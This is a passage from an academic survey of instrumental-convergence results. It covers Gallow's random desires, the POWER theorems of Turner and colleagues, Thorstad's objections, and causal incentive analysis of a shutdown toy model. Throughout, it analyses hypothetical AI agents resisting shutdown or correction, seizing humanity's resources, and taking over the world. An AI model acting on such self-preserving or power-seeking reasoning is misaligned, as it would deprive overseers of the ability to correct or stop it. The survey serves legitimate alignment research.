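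Many pairs of situations have no ranking. Suppose there are four outcomes. In the first situation, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that values one outcome at 0 and the others at 1 does better in the first situation, where its expected value is 1 rather than 5/6. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the others at 0 does better in the second, where its expected value is 1/2 rather than 1/3. Tarsney uses this kind of example to prove that no complete ranking of situations could be convergent, even in the weak sense.

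If the agent can choose which of these two abilities to have, and the choice affects nothing else, the ability is a bottleneck. Both agents have a control incentive on it, but they want it to take different values, and Tarsney's conditions don't determine which kind of agent is more common. He thinks convergence is most useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most agents would want such power unless getting it required large sacrifices or they could expect a very good result without it.

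### Gallow's randomly drawn desires

Gallow also draws goals at random but reaches more sceptical conclusions. He draws a value for each complete way the world might be, independently and from distributions that are symmetric around the same average. He proves that in any one-off decision, however complicated, a goal drawn this way is as likely to favour option *A* over option *B* as the reverse.

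This holds even if *A* is survival and *B* is destruction. It conflicts with the earlier figure of 90% partly because Gallow lets goals distinguish between worlds according to what the agent did. He treats doing nothing while switched on and being switched off as different worlds, which a goal can value separately. He defends this choice with the example of an agent that mainly wants to calculate digits of π and must decide whether to take a break to use humanity's atoms for something else. A model in which only the final outcome matters would rule out the agent preferring not to interrupt its calculations. In a graph, caring about the action itself adds an arrow directly from the decision to the utility, so survival and resources are no longer bottlenecks.

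This change affects the direction of control incentives more than their existence. Suppose again that *X* equals *D*, and that the four combinations of *D* and *X* have values drawn independently from one continuous distribution. The agent can reach only (1, 1) and (0, 0), and picks the better. The nested counterfactual keeps the agent's choice of *D* but changes *X*, which gives a combination the agent could not have reached. The value of this combination differs from that of the chosen one with probability 1, so there is a control incentive. But the chosen value is the better of two draws, so a third independent draw exceeds it with probability 1/3. The agent's influence on *X* therefore helps it for two thirds of goals and hurts it for the rest.

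Gallow finds three biases in what random agents choose. If all the values also have the same normal distribution, agents are more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. The expected utility of an act that could lead to several worlds is an average of their values, so it is less likely to be very high or very low. The act is therefore less likely to be the best option. In his example with three acts, agents choose them with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%. This bias has no obvious counterpart among control incentives, because how much an act leaves to chance is a feature of a whole probability distribution, not of one variable.

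Agents also lean towards choices that allow more choices later. Gallow imagines an agent that each day can take that day's prize or wait for the next. Taking the first prize is best only if it beats every later one. If there are ten prizes and their values come from the same distribution, the probability that the first is best is 1/10. The same reasoning can favour survival. An agent that keeps running might have *n* worlds to choose from, while a stopped agent ends up in a different one. If the values of all these worlds come from the same distribution, running is better with probability *n*/(*n* + 1).

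But staying alive doesn't always bring more choices. In another of Gallow's examples, an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. Roulette offers more later choices, so most random agents prefer it, all else being equal. The prospect of more choices can therefore lead agents to control their survival in one environment and risk it in another.

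The third bias is towards keeping one's present desires. Suppose an agent will later choose between *a* and *b*, but changing its desires would make it choose *a*. If it keeps its desires, it can have whichever it now prefers. Gallow shows that the probability of keeping them is above 1/2, even if the agent may care about the change itself. The probability is exactly 2/3 if the values of the three relevant worlds come from one distribution, since changing is best only if the changed world is the best of the three. These results assume that the agent judges the later choice by its present desires. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (accepted by *Philosophical Studies*), Helena Ward, Jen Semler and their co-author deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals at all.

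All three biases are compatible with a low probability of any particular act. Gallow compares them to people's fondness for round numbers. Someone asked for a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to say either.

The least realistic part of Gallow's method is that it treats the values of different worlds as independent. Most goals that anyone would describe give similar values to similar worlds. An agent that likes a world with a thousand paperclips will probably like one with a thousand and one. In a reply to comments on a draft of the paper, Gallow says he chose the most natural distribution he could think of and asks critics which one they would use instead.

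### Goals that are simple to describe

One way to count goals is to give more weight to those with short descriptions. *Instrumental convergence*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, defines a convergent strategy as one that contains the best policies for "most compactly describable goals". Its informal standard is that at least 90% of utility functions should favour the strategy, and it suggests counting them by imagining a simple language for writing them down.

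Under the page's standard, showing that a strategy is convergent means comparing it with the best alternative rather than with doing nothing, so usefulness alone is not enough. A $20,000 plane ticket would get someone to San Francisco, but a $400 ticket would too, and it would leave more money for other things. A control incentive does not automatically meet this standard, as the example of the expensive charge showed.

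According to the page, an agent will use every unit of energy it can get if, for every plan, there is a better plan that uses one more unit. A goal of making as many paperclips as possible plausibly meets this condition. The condition isn't met if the goal can be fully achieved in a limited region with limited effort and the agent is also penalized for its impact on the world. The page claims that most utility functions in a simple language would lack this combination of features, but it does not specify a language or count the functions.

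Weighting goals by simplicity favors goals with short descriptions, which mention few things, so the utility tends to have few direct causes. The goal of making paperclips does not mention how the agent gets its energy, so there is no arrow from the method to the utility. This brings energy closer to being a bottleneck than it is for Gallow's random desires. Getting energy can still lower the utility indirectly, as it does for the chess robot, even though the robot's goal is very simple.

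Simplicity is less useful for determining which value of a variable agents favour. Any language that can describe a utility function *U* can also describe −*U* with a few extra symbols. In the model *U* = *aX* + *bD*, negating *U* reverses the signs of both *a* and *b*, so for every goal that favours *X* = 1, another with a description of nearly the same length favours *X* = 0.

The result is different if *X* gives the agent more options. Suppose a running agent can set the number of paperclips to 0, 1 or 2, while an agent that is off leaves it at 1. By running, an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible can get 2 instead of 1, and an agent that wants as few as possible can get 0 instead of 1. The two goals are opposites, but both favour running because a running agent can move the number in either direction.

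## Theorems that most goals favour keeping options open

Several researchers have proved general versions of the observation that even opposite goals can favour staying on. They take one environment and work out which choice is best under many different goals, whereas incentive analysis is used to find which variables an agent with one given goal has a use for controlling.

### Taking resources from a region

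*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models a universe divided into regions. The agent acts separately in each region but has a single pool of resources, and what it can do in a region depends on the resources it spends there. Actions may use up resources or produce new ones. The agent scores each region's final state and follows the plan with the highest total score.

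Suppose people live in one region and the agent is indifferent to it, meaning that every state of the region gets the same score. The agent's only reason to act there is to get resources for use elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the term "cheap lunch" for a plan in one region that gives back whatever it borrows and at some point yields something new. Their example is solar panels, which repay the energy it takes to make them. They prove three results:

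- Some optimal plan takes resources from the region if there is a cheap lunch there that needs only what an optimal plan for the other regions leaves unspent.
- Every optimal plan takes resources from the region if the new resources would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them.
- The same holds for an agent that does care about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere exceeds the most that the region's state could matter to it.

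For example, suppose an agent can score 5 in the other regions with the resources it already has, or 8 if it also uses the energy in the people's region. It will take the energy if ruining that region would lower its score by less than 3.

They also describe a toy universe in which each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit for one unit of energy or spend a unit to flip a bit, and it wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Even if it is indifferent to a region, it burns all the bits there, or all but one, provided the other regions start with enough 0s to be worth flipping. If it cares about the region, it turns bits into 1s or burns them, leaving at most one 0.

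Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to argue that a powerful AI system would have reason to take the Earth's energy even though space contains far more, unless collecting it would use more resources than it yields. They are responding to people who expect such systems to ignore humanity because of the energy available in space. The agent in their model also trades with people only while trade gains it more than taking resources by force.

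They describe their theorems as mathematically easy, and much follows from the assumption that an extra resource never hurts. The theorems don't measure how many goals satisfy their conditions. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, reasonably classes the result as a claim about trade-offs between values. In the numerical example, the outcome depends entirely on whether the agent's aversion to ruining the region exceeds 3, and the theorem doesn't establish how common agents with so strong an aversion are.

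The model is less suited to studying survival, because the agent stands outside the universe it acts on. Benson-Tilsen and Soares can represent the agent's death only by stipulating that it loses its useful actions if some region enters a certain state.

### Markov decision processes and POWER

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, compare numbers of goals. They use Markov decision processes, the standard model of an agent in reinforcement learning. At each step the agent sees the current state and picks an action, and the state and action alone determine the probabilities for the next state. The agent's goal is a reward function, which gives each state a number.

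A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 sets how much future rewards count. The agent multiplies a reward *t* steps away by γ to the power *t*, so a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its size if γ is 0.9 and about nine tenths if γ is 0.99. An optimal policy maximizes the expected total of these discounted rewards.

The following small example comes from no source. An agent can switch itself off at the start or stay on, and if it stays on it chooses one of three final states:

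```
start → off                   lasts forever
start → on → A, B or C        each lasts forever
```

Turner and colleagues understand power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Their measure of it, POWER, is an average over reward functions *R* drawn from some distribution:

```
POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [ V*(s, γ) − R(s) ]
```

Here *V\*(s, γ)* is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy would collect from state *s*. The formula subtracts *R(s)*, the reward for being in *s* now, because the agent can no longer affect it. The factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If the agent gets the same reward *r* at every later step, those rewards have a discounted total of *r* × γ/(1 − γ), and multiplying by the factor gives *r*.

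Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent that is off gets the reward for "off" at every later step, which is 1/2 on average, so the POWER of "off" is 1/2. An agent that is on can move to whichever of A, B and C has the highest reward. The largest of three draws is 3/4 on average, so the POWER of "on" is 3/4.

These figures depend on the distribution. If the agent's reward were certain to be 1 in "off" and 0 everywhere else, "off" would have a POWER of 1 and "on" a POWER of 0. Turner and colleagues note this about their own examples. So to claim that being off gives an agent less power, they need a way to compare states that does not depend on one choice of distribution.

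### Orbits and the meaning of "most"

The theorems use the orbit of a reward function, which is the set of all functions produced by rearranging its rewards among the states.

In the example, let the final states "off", A, B and C have four different rewards, and let γ be so close to 1 that only the final state matters. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to assign the four rewards. "Off" gets the highest reward in 6 of them, so those 6 favour switching off and the other 18 favour staying on. If the rewards of "start" and "on" are rearranged as well, 540 of the 720 assignments favour staying on, the same proportion. If a running agent could choose among *n* final states instead of three, the share favouring staying on would be *n*/(*n* + 1).

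The proof for the general case uses the same idea. Swapping the rewards of "off" and A turns any reward function that favours switching off into one that favours staying on. Different functions remain different after the swap, so at least as many functions favour staying on as favour switching off.

Turner and colleagues use "most" in a weaker sense than the ordinary one. An inequality holds for most reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members satisfy it strictly as strictly satisfy its reverse, so a split of twelve against twelve would count. They also prove that if one choice offers something useful beyond a copy of what the other offers, then in at least one orbit more reward functions favour it than favour the other.

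In another respect the claim is strong, because it covers every orbit. Even if a reward function puts all its value on "off", most of its rearrangements favour staying on. This count doesn't require drawing a goal at random, but turning it into a probability requires treating the members of an orbit as equally likely. Tarsney's requirement that a random goal favour no outcome in advance makes them equally likely.

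In the example, the share of goals that favour staying on and the POWER of "on" are both 3/4 only by coincidence. If each state's reward were the cube of a uniform draw, the ranking of the states would be the same, so 3/4 of goals would still favour staying on. But the POWER of "on" would fall to 1/2 and that of "off" to 1/4.

### The discount rate and the symmetry

An impatient agent has less reason to keep its options open. In the example, staying on brings one step of the reward for "on", followed by the best of A, B and C forever. Switching off brings the reward for "off" from the next step. After rescaling, the agent compares

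```
R(off)    with    (1 − γ) × R(on) + γ × (best of A, B and C)
```

With uniform draws, the chance that *R*(off) is the smaller number equals the average of the right-hand side, which is (1 − γ)/2 + 3γ/4, or 1/2 + γ/4:

| Discount rate γ | Share of goals that favour staying on |
|---|---|
| near 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62.5% |
| 0.9 | 72.5% |
| near 1 | 75% |

Turner and colleagues prove one theorem that holds for every discount rate, but it requires a strict symmetry. One choice must offer an exact step-by-step copy of everything the other offers, once states are swapped in pairs. The example fails this test because the agent reaches "off" one step sooner than it could reach A, B or C.

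The main theorem applies to agents that maximize average reward over the long run, which corresponds to a γ of 1. Delays don't matter to these agents, so the symmetry only has to cover where they end up. The places reachable by one choice must include a relabelled copy of the places reachable by the other, and neither set may overlap with the rest of the agent's long-run possibilities. The example meets these conditions because swapping "off" with A gives the required copy.

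The theorem implies that, for any given state, most reward functions favour ending up somewhere else. A robot that maximizes average reward will usually not stay forever on the exact centre of the floor, though it may pass over it. Shutdown is different because an agent cannot leave it, so the agent can end up elsewhere only by avoiding shutdown completely. Turner and colleagues apply this to the video game Pac-Man. Meeting a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leads to thousands of other possibilities. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, although few of them resemble the game's usual score.

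Randomness can break the symmetry. Suppose a running agent gets the final state it aims for with probability 1/2 and each of the other two with probability 1/4, so only "off" can be reached with certainty. Let the rewards of the four outcomes be 10, 9, 8 and 0. If "off" has the reward of 8, a running agent can expect at most 0.5 × 10 + 0.25 × 9 + 0.25 × 0 = 7.25, so switching off is better. Switching off is also better if "off" has the reward of 9 or 10, so it is better in 18 of the 24 ways to assign the rewards. With rewards of 10, 2, 1 and 0, however, staying on is better in 18 of the 24.

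With independent uniform draws, 9/16 of goals still favour staying on, so the tendency is weaker but doesn't disappear. However, the claim about every orbit fails. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness makes their condition hard to meet, and they hope for results about sets of options that are only "almost similar". Tarsney similarly argues that power is of limited use for prediction because it can't rank some options.

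Even where the symmetry holds, optimal agents don't necessarily seek POWER. In a simple example, three rooms are connected by one-way doors, and a robot can stay in any of them forever. It can enter the first room, which leaves all three available, or go directly to the second, which leaves two. With uniformly distributed rewards and a γ near 1, the POWER of the first room is about 3/4 and that of the second is about 2/3. But entering the first room is optimal only if it has the highest reward, which is true for one goal in three. For the other goals, it wastes a step. Turner and colleagues use an environment with the same POWER values to show that seeking POWER can be a detour.

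### Agents that do not maximize

The theorems so far make the demanding assumption that agents are optimal. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, yet nobody would say that you have the power to win the lottery. They suggest measuring an agent's POWER by the best policy it knows about. With uniform rewards and γ near 1, an agent that can reach five final states but knows the way to only three then has a POWER of 3/4. Learning the other two routes raises it to 5/6.

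Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, go further and replace optimality with *retargetability*. They consider any procedure that takes a setting, such as a utility function, and produces a decision. The procedure is retargetable from a set of outcomes *S* to another set *L* if changing the setting can redirect it from *S* to *L*. In full, there must be *n* ways of permuting the setting that satisfy three conditions:

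1. Whenever a setting makes *S* more likely than *L*, each of the *n* permutations produces a setting that makes *L* more likely than *S*.
2. The procedure can accept all the permuted settings.
3. Different permutations never produce the same setting, even when they start from different ones.

In every orbit, at least *n* times as many settings then favour *L* as favour *S*. The proof matches each setting that favours *S* with *n* settings that favour *L*, and no two settings share a match. The four-outcome example has three such permutations, which swap "off" with A, B or C. This explains the ratio of 18 to 6, whereas the earlier theorem guaranteed only that at least as many settings would favour staying on as favour "off".

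Turner and Tadepalli show that many ways of choosing outcomes meet the condition, including any that depend only on the expected utilities of the available options. In the four-outcome example with rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0, five rules for picking a final state give these results:

| Rule | Staying on is likelier | Equally likely | Switching off is likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the best state | 18 | 0 | 6 |
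| Pick the worst state | 18 | 0 | 6 |
| Pick at random among states worth at least 2 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Pick at random among all four | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Always pick "off" | 0 | 0 | 24 |

Every rule except the last is retargetable. An agent that follows the fourth rule has the strongest tendency to stay on, although it isn't pursuing anything. It ends up on because three of the four states require it to be on. So the theorem covers far more than agents that seek power as a means to something, and "tend to seek power" overstates what it proves. Bostrom's thesis concerns agents that want things because they are useful, but the theorem can also hold for agents that want nothing.

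A tendency to survive also requires a procedure that settings can redirect from one final outcome to another, not just from one immediate move to another. Turner and Tadepalli give the example of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player starts with five possible moves. Suppose the player will die unless the first move is down. If the procedure picks the move with the highest immediate reward, at least four times as many settings favour the other moves as favour going down, so the player will usually die. If it picks the final outcome with the highest reward, the player will usually go down and live. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that training methods will become more retargetable between final outcomes as they improve.

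### From most permutations to likely agents

Thorstad considers how far such theorems support an argument he takes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. The argument is that by 2070 people will be able to build powerful AI agents and will have strong reasons to do so, but that aligned agents, whose goals are the ones people want, will be much harder to build than misaligned agents that still look attractive to use. On this account, some misaligned agents will seek power over people, and this will grow into the disempowerment of all humanity, which will be a catastrophe. Instrumental convergence is supposed to support the steps about alignment and power-seeking. A theorem about permutations supports them only with further premises, and Thorstad objects to several of those premises.

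One such premise is that what holds for most permutations will hold for most agents that people build. Thorstad replies that an agent maximizes its own values, not permutations of them. He imagines a choice between helping an old lady across the street, robbing her, blackmailing her and murdering her, which he values at 1, −100, −150 and −500 respectively. In 18 of the 24 arrangements of these numbers, one of the crimes has the highest value. This does not mean he was lucky to be someone who would help her, because his values come from a process of learning that made the other arrangements very unlikely. Adding more crimes to the list would not make him more likely to commit one.

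Turner and colleagues largely concede this. They write that their count treats every member of an orbit alike, although some may be more likely than others in practice. They suggest expecting an arbitrary reward function to favour power-seeking only when we have no other information, and add that we do have some, because designers try to specify good reward functions. They reply that designers may still find it hard to specify a reward function that doesn't favour power-seeking.

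This reply gets weaker as the agent's options multiply, because a fixed amount of care in design then achieves less. Suppose the design process makes each reward function that favours switching off 30 times as likely as each one that favours staying on. In the four-outcome example, where a running agent can reach three final states, about 91% of agents would then favour switching off. If a running agent could reach 1,000 final states, the figure would be about 3%.

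But a design process can rule out many reward functions at once. Almost all strings of letters are gibberish, yet trained language models write grammatical sentences, because training rules out nearly all the gibberish together. Training that taught an agent to accept being switched off might likewise rule out most of an orbit, and the number of permutations would then matter little. The theorems don't model how well training does this. As Thorstad put it in the 2024 version, such results show at most that designers should apply some judgement.

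A better reply appeals to retargetability. People want general-purpose systems because users can give them many different goals, so at least some of the other settings are realistic. This helps somewhat, but users' requests are not permutations of one another. A user may ask a robot to clean the kitchen one day and the bathroom the next, but nobody asks for a permutation that gives a burning house the value a clean kitchen used to have.

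In the 2024 version, Thorstad also raised a weaker objection, that the models treat AI systems as wise enough to overpower humanity but foolish enough to fit a simple form of reinforcement learning. But Turner and colleagues use a Markov decision process to describe which choices are best under a goal, whatever method the agent uses to find them, and a reward function can give great weight to human welfare. The objection would be serious if someone used the theorems to predict how agents learn.

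### Counting the ways to be off

The count also depends on how many states the modeller distinguishes. Thorstad proposes replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move through freely but never leave. Each state stands for something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do outside, so the theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it.

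Suppose the four-outcome example has twelve dream states instead of a single "off" state, while A, B and C stay the same. The best of the 15 final states is then in Dreamland for 12/15, or 80%, of the arrangements. With a single "off" state, "off" was best in 25% of arrangements.

Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If the result holds, developers have an easy remedy, which is to teach their systems about Dreamland. If a sophisticated agent would instead treat all the dream states alike, those states shouldn't be counted separately, but the original argument against shutdown relied on such a count.

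Accepting the result concedes less than Thorstad suggests. Dreamland is not much of a remedy, because it would attract most *permuted* goals, while a developer has to deal with the goal that the system actually has. An agent that wants paperclips to exist is indifferent between counting sheep and counting goats, so it will stay out.

Treating the dream states alike is the more natural response, but counting them as one outcome while A, B and C count as three requires knowing something about what agents care about. That is reasonable for goals such as making paperclips, since a running agent can produce different numbers of them and a dreaming agent can't. But the theorem then depends on an assumption about goals as well as on the structure of the environment, and it was appealing because it seemed to depend only on the environment.

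### From open options to disempowered people

The last gap is between keeping options open and taking power away from people. Thorstad calls this "premise shifting". He thinks the theorems of Turner and colleagues most naturally support the claim that agents would resist being switched off if they were already pursuing goals that would disempower humanity. This would explain why people could not stop a takeover, but not why an agent would attempt one.

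If the theorems apply, they cover not just agents with catastrophic goals but also an agent whose goal is only slightly wrong. Such an agent would have a reason to prevent its operators from correcting it. This affects how hard alignment is, because correcting mistakes after deployment is one of the main ways engineers make anything safe. The theorems do not show that the agent would disempower humanity, and it might avoid shutdown by mild means, such as being useful.

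Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal policies with a discount factor γ near 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Thorstad asks what would support this. An agent might need resources to keep its options open, but he cites Gallow's point that disempowering people could close options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. And POWER measures only how well placed an agent is to achieve its goals, and being well placed also helps an agent that wants to help humanity, drink green tea or save the whales.

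Keeping options open can be harmless. In an example from Turner and colleagues, a robot crossing a room will usually avoid breaking a vase, because breaking it would leave the robot with fewer options. The same reasoning applies to avoiding shutdown, but here it protects something people value.

Turner and colleagues write that they do not yet formally understand "if, when, or why" agents that seek POWER tend to disempower others, and that their results don't prove that superintelligent AI systems will seek power. Turner (2022) makes much stronger claims in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, the dissertation that includes this work. He suggests that an intelligent agent would very probably resist correction, since most goals conflict with ours, and predicts that most possible objectives would give a highly intelligent AI system an incentive to take over the world. These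 predictions depend on the premises that Thorstad disputes, above all that the goals people give to AI systems resemble most possible goals.

The model of Benson-Tilsen and Soares comes closer to closing the gap, because it includes a region where people live and gives the agent a reason to strip it of resources. But the agent does so only if it cares less about the region than about what the resources would achieve elsewhere. Thorstad holds that we still need an argument that AI systems will care so little about people. In the 2024 version, he adds that existing systems already reproduce many human moral judgements, so we can't assume they are ignorant of morality. Turner's answer in the dissertation is that an AI system may know what people want and still not do it, because knowing what people value is different from having it as a goal.

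## Both methods applied to one shutdown problem

Incentive analysis and the theorems of Turner and colleagues both apply to a small environment in which an agent either switches itself off for good or stays on and moves to one of three final states, A, B or C. The agent's goal gives a different reward to each of the four final states (off, A, B and C), and staying on is better under 18 of the 24 ways to arrange these rewards.

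### The environment as a diagram

In their work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues draw a Markov decision process with separate variables for the state, the action and the reward at each time step. For a problem this small, a single decision is enough. The following diagram and the calculations based on it come from no source:

```
D   the plan: off, A, B or C
S   whether the agent runs: 0 if the plan is "off", otherwise 1
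F   the final state
U   the reward for the final state

D → S,   D → F,   S → F,   F → U
```

The agent always starts in the same state, so it has nothing to observe. The diagram leaves out the reward for passing through "on", which hardly matters to an agent with a discount rate γ close to 1. The diagram has a path from *D* through *S* and *F* to *U*, so it admits a control incentive on whether the agent runs.

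Suppose the rewards are 10 for A, 4 for "off", 3 for B and 2 for C. The agent plans A and gets 10. If it kept this plan but *S* had the value that goes with the plan "off", the agent couldn't carry it out and the utility would be 4, so there is a control incentive on *S*. The same reasoning covers all 18 arrangements in which A, B or C has the highest reward.

### Running with a plan to be off

In the other six arrangements, "off" has the highest reward, so the agent plans "off". Under any other plan, it would be running. Evaluating the nested counterfactual therefore requires the utility of an agent that planned to be off but is running anyway.

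The Markov decision process doesn't contain this case, because an agent that chooses to switch off always ends up off. A structural causal influence model must contain it. In the definition that Carey and colleagues give, the function for a variable assigns it a value for every combination of its parents' values, including combinations that no policy produces. The modeller has to decide what happens, and the number of arrangements with a control incentive on *S* depends on that decision:

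| If the machine runs with the plan "off" | Arrangements with a control incentive on *S* |
|---|---|
| It goes to A | 24 of 24 |
| It gets the same reward as if it were off | 18 of 24 |
| It goes to A with probability 1%, and otherwise gets the same reward as if it were off | 24 of 24 |
| It idles in a fifth state with a reward of its own | 120 of 120 |

The figure of 18 holds only if the expected reward for running with the plan "off" exactly equals the reward for being off. Even a 1% chance of going to A restores the missing six.

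The idle state also makes a gain possible. In six of the 120 ways to order five different rewards, idling has the highest reward and "off" has the second highest. The agent plans "off" because no plan leads to idling, but it would do better if it kept that plan and ran. In all the other orderings, and in every other row of the table, the change to *S* that creates the incentive lowers the agent's expected utility.

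Turner and colleagues' definition of a policy fills the gap without inventing anything about the machine. Under their definition, a policy specifies an action for every state, including states the agent never reaches, so an agent that switches itself off also has a rule for what to do if it were on. Let *D* be such a policy, combining a choice between "off" and "on" with a choice among A, B and C. When "off" has the highest reward, three of the six policies are optimal, and they differ only in where the agent would go if it were on. Setting *S* to 1 sends the agent to A, B or C, which all have lower rewards than "off". The incentive is therefore present under every optimal policy in all 24 arrangements.

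This is the better choice for an agent that could still act if someone kept its power on. The figure of 18 would suit a machine that does nothing when forced to run, if its goal values doing nothing and being off equally. Records of normal use couldn't settle which description is right, because in normal use the machine never runs with the plan "off". Engineers would have to block the switch and see what happened.

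The uncertainty affects only agents that do best when they are off. The agents that might resist being switched off are those in the 18 arrangements that favour staying on, and for them the incentive is present however the modeller resolves the uncertainty.

### Fewer outcomes, the same graph

If B and C become unavailable, a running agent can only go to A. The plan and the final state then each have two possible values instead of four, but the variables and arrows are the same, so the path test gives the same result.

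A has a higher reward than "off" in 12 of the 24 arrangements, so the share of goals that favours staying on falls from 3/4 to 1/2. With rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the POWER of "on" also falls from 3/4 to 1/2, the same as that of "off". Yet if a machine that runs with the plan "off" goes to A, all 24 arrangements still have a control incentive on *S*. An agent that can choose only between "off" and A has a use for controlling the switch, just as one with more choices does, but half of these agents want to be off.

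The graph can also change while the outcomes stay the same. Suppose an operator decides whether the machine runs, and the agent chooses only where to go if it is running. The arrow from *D* to *S* disappears, which rules out a control incentive on *S* whatever the rewards are. The POWER of "on" and "off" is still 3/4 and 1/2, because POWER measures how well an agent could do from a state, not whether the agent can reach that state. In this respect POWER resembles the older notion of value of control.

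Turner and colleagues' definition of power-seeking accounts for the agent's abilities. One action seeks more POWER than another if the states it leads to have, on average, at least as much POWER. If only the operator controls the switch, "on" is equally likely whichever action the agent takes. Both methods therefore show that the agent cannot seek the more powerful state. The incentive method derives this from a missing arrow, while Turner and colleagues' method derives it from the probabilities of the next state.

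### Options that the agent does not need

An agent can enter a state with high POWER for reasons unrelated to the extra options there. If the rewards are 10 for A, 4 for "off", 3 for B and 2 for C, the agent stays on to reach A, and it would do the same if B and C didn't exist.

Incentive analysis can separate these reasons if the diagram has a variable *O* for whether B and C are available. Let *O* be 1 if the agent plans to stay on and 0 if it plans to switch off, with an arrow from *D* to *O* and another from *O* to *F*. A running agent that planned B or C goes to A if it finds them unavailable. The 24 arrangements then fall into four equal groups:

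| Arrangements | Best plan | Best plan if B and C did not exist | Control incentive on *O*? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 with A highest | A | A | no |
| 6 with B or C highest, and A above "off" | B or C | A | yes |
| 6 with B or C highest, and "off" above A | B or C | off | yes |
| 6 with "off" highest | off | off | no |

The agent stays on in 18 arrangements, and in all of them it moves to the state with more POWER. It has a control incentive on the extra options in only 12 of them and stays on because of those options in only 6. The definition of power-seeking doesn't distinguish among the 18, so a count of agents that enter powerful states can overstate how many have power as a subgoal.

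The count is still useful to someone who wants to switch the machine off, because all 18 agents put up the same resistance, whether or not they have any use for B and C. But their reasons for resisting matter to an engineer who hopes to make the agent accept shutdown by closing off B and C, because that would work for only six of the 18.

### Effects that the agent would rather avoid

An agent can also have a control incentive on something it would prefer not to affect, like the tyre wear of the robot that takes the fast road. Suppose running wears out one of the machine's parts, and this wear *W* lowers the utility by 1. An agent that got 10 from A now gets 9, and it has a control incentive on *W*.

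The Markov decision process treats wear as part of a single outcome state, "A with a worn part", which has a reward of 9. The four rewards are now 9, 4, 2 and 1, and 18 of their 24 arrangements still favour staying on and therefore lead to a worn part. Concluding that most goals give agents a reason to wear out the part would be the same kind of mistake as reading the control incentive as a desire for wear.

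If the utility did not depend on wear, the two methods would give different results. No path would lead from *W* to *U*, so there would be no control incentive. But the part would still wear out in 18 of the 24 arrangements, now purely as a side effect.

The definition of an instrumental goal that Everitt and colleagues use in their work on reward tampering correctly excludes wear in either case, because wear never increases the reward. Running increases the reward in 18 arrangements, and being off increases it in the other six. But this definition still concerns one goal at a time.

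### What each method needs and provides

The path test, the control incentive and the theorems about most goals require different information:

| | Path test | Control incentive | Theorems about most goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is fixed | The graph | The graph, all functions and probabilities, and one goal | The states, the actions and the probabilities of moving between states |
| What varies | The functions, probabilities and goal | The decision's effect on one variable | Which state gets which reward |
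| What the result is about | A variable | A variable | An action or a set of final states |
| Direction | None | None in the definition, but the sign of the difference supplies one | Towards the choice with more options |
| Strength | None | The size of the change in utility | The share of goals |
| Knowledge required | Which variables directly affect which | Everything in the model, including cases that never occur | How the environment works, but not the agent's goal |

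Neither approach is good at comparing the strength of incentives. Everitt and colleagues write that their results about graphs can't help with this. The full model gives a number, such as the drop from 10 to 4 when the machine stops running, but that number is hard to compare between agents because doubling all of an agent's rewards doubles the drop without changing its behavior.

The share of goals doesn't have this problem, but a share of 3/4 doesn't show whether the agents that stay on would sacrifice much to do so. A reward of 10 for A and 9.9 for "off" counts the same as a reward of 10 for A and 0 for "off". Turner and colleagues asked whether a theorem that holds for a million permutations guarantees a more pronounced incentive than one that holds for a single permutation. The later work on retargetable procedures gives a partial answer. A larger number of suitable permutations guarantees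 the tendency in a larger majority of settings, but doesn't necessarily make it stronger in any one agent.

The two methods suit different people because they require different knowledge. A graph suits a developer who knows what affects what but not by how much. The theorems suit someone thinking about future systems, who may know that a machine can be switched off but not what it will be built to do. However, the theorems require more knowledge of the environment than a graph does, because the symmetries they rely on depend on exactly which outcomes the agent can reach.

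### A distribution of goals on a fixed graph

The two approaches could be combined by fixing the graph and every function except the utility, then drawing the utility at random. Tarsney already draws goals at random for a fixed tree of choices. With a causal graph, one could also ask which variable an effect passes through. For each variable, one could then calculate how many goals produce a control incentive, which value of the variable they favour, and how much utility depends on it.

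The shutdown problem shows what this would look like. Suppose the agent first decides only whether to stay on, and if it is running, it goes to the best final state it can reach. This removes the unspecified case, because a running agent always has somewhere to go. The rewards of the final states are independent uniform draws between 0 and 1. "Reversing *S*" in the table below means switching off an agent that chose to stay on, or turning on one that chose to be off:

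| | A, B and C available | Only A available |
|---|---|---|
| Goals with a control incentive on *S* | all | all |
| Goals that favour running | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Average loss from reversing *S*, from goals that favour running | 0.30 | 1/6 |
| Average loss from reversing *S*, from goals that favour being off | 0.05 | 1/6 |
| Difference between the two losses | 0.25 | 0 |

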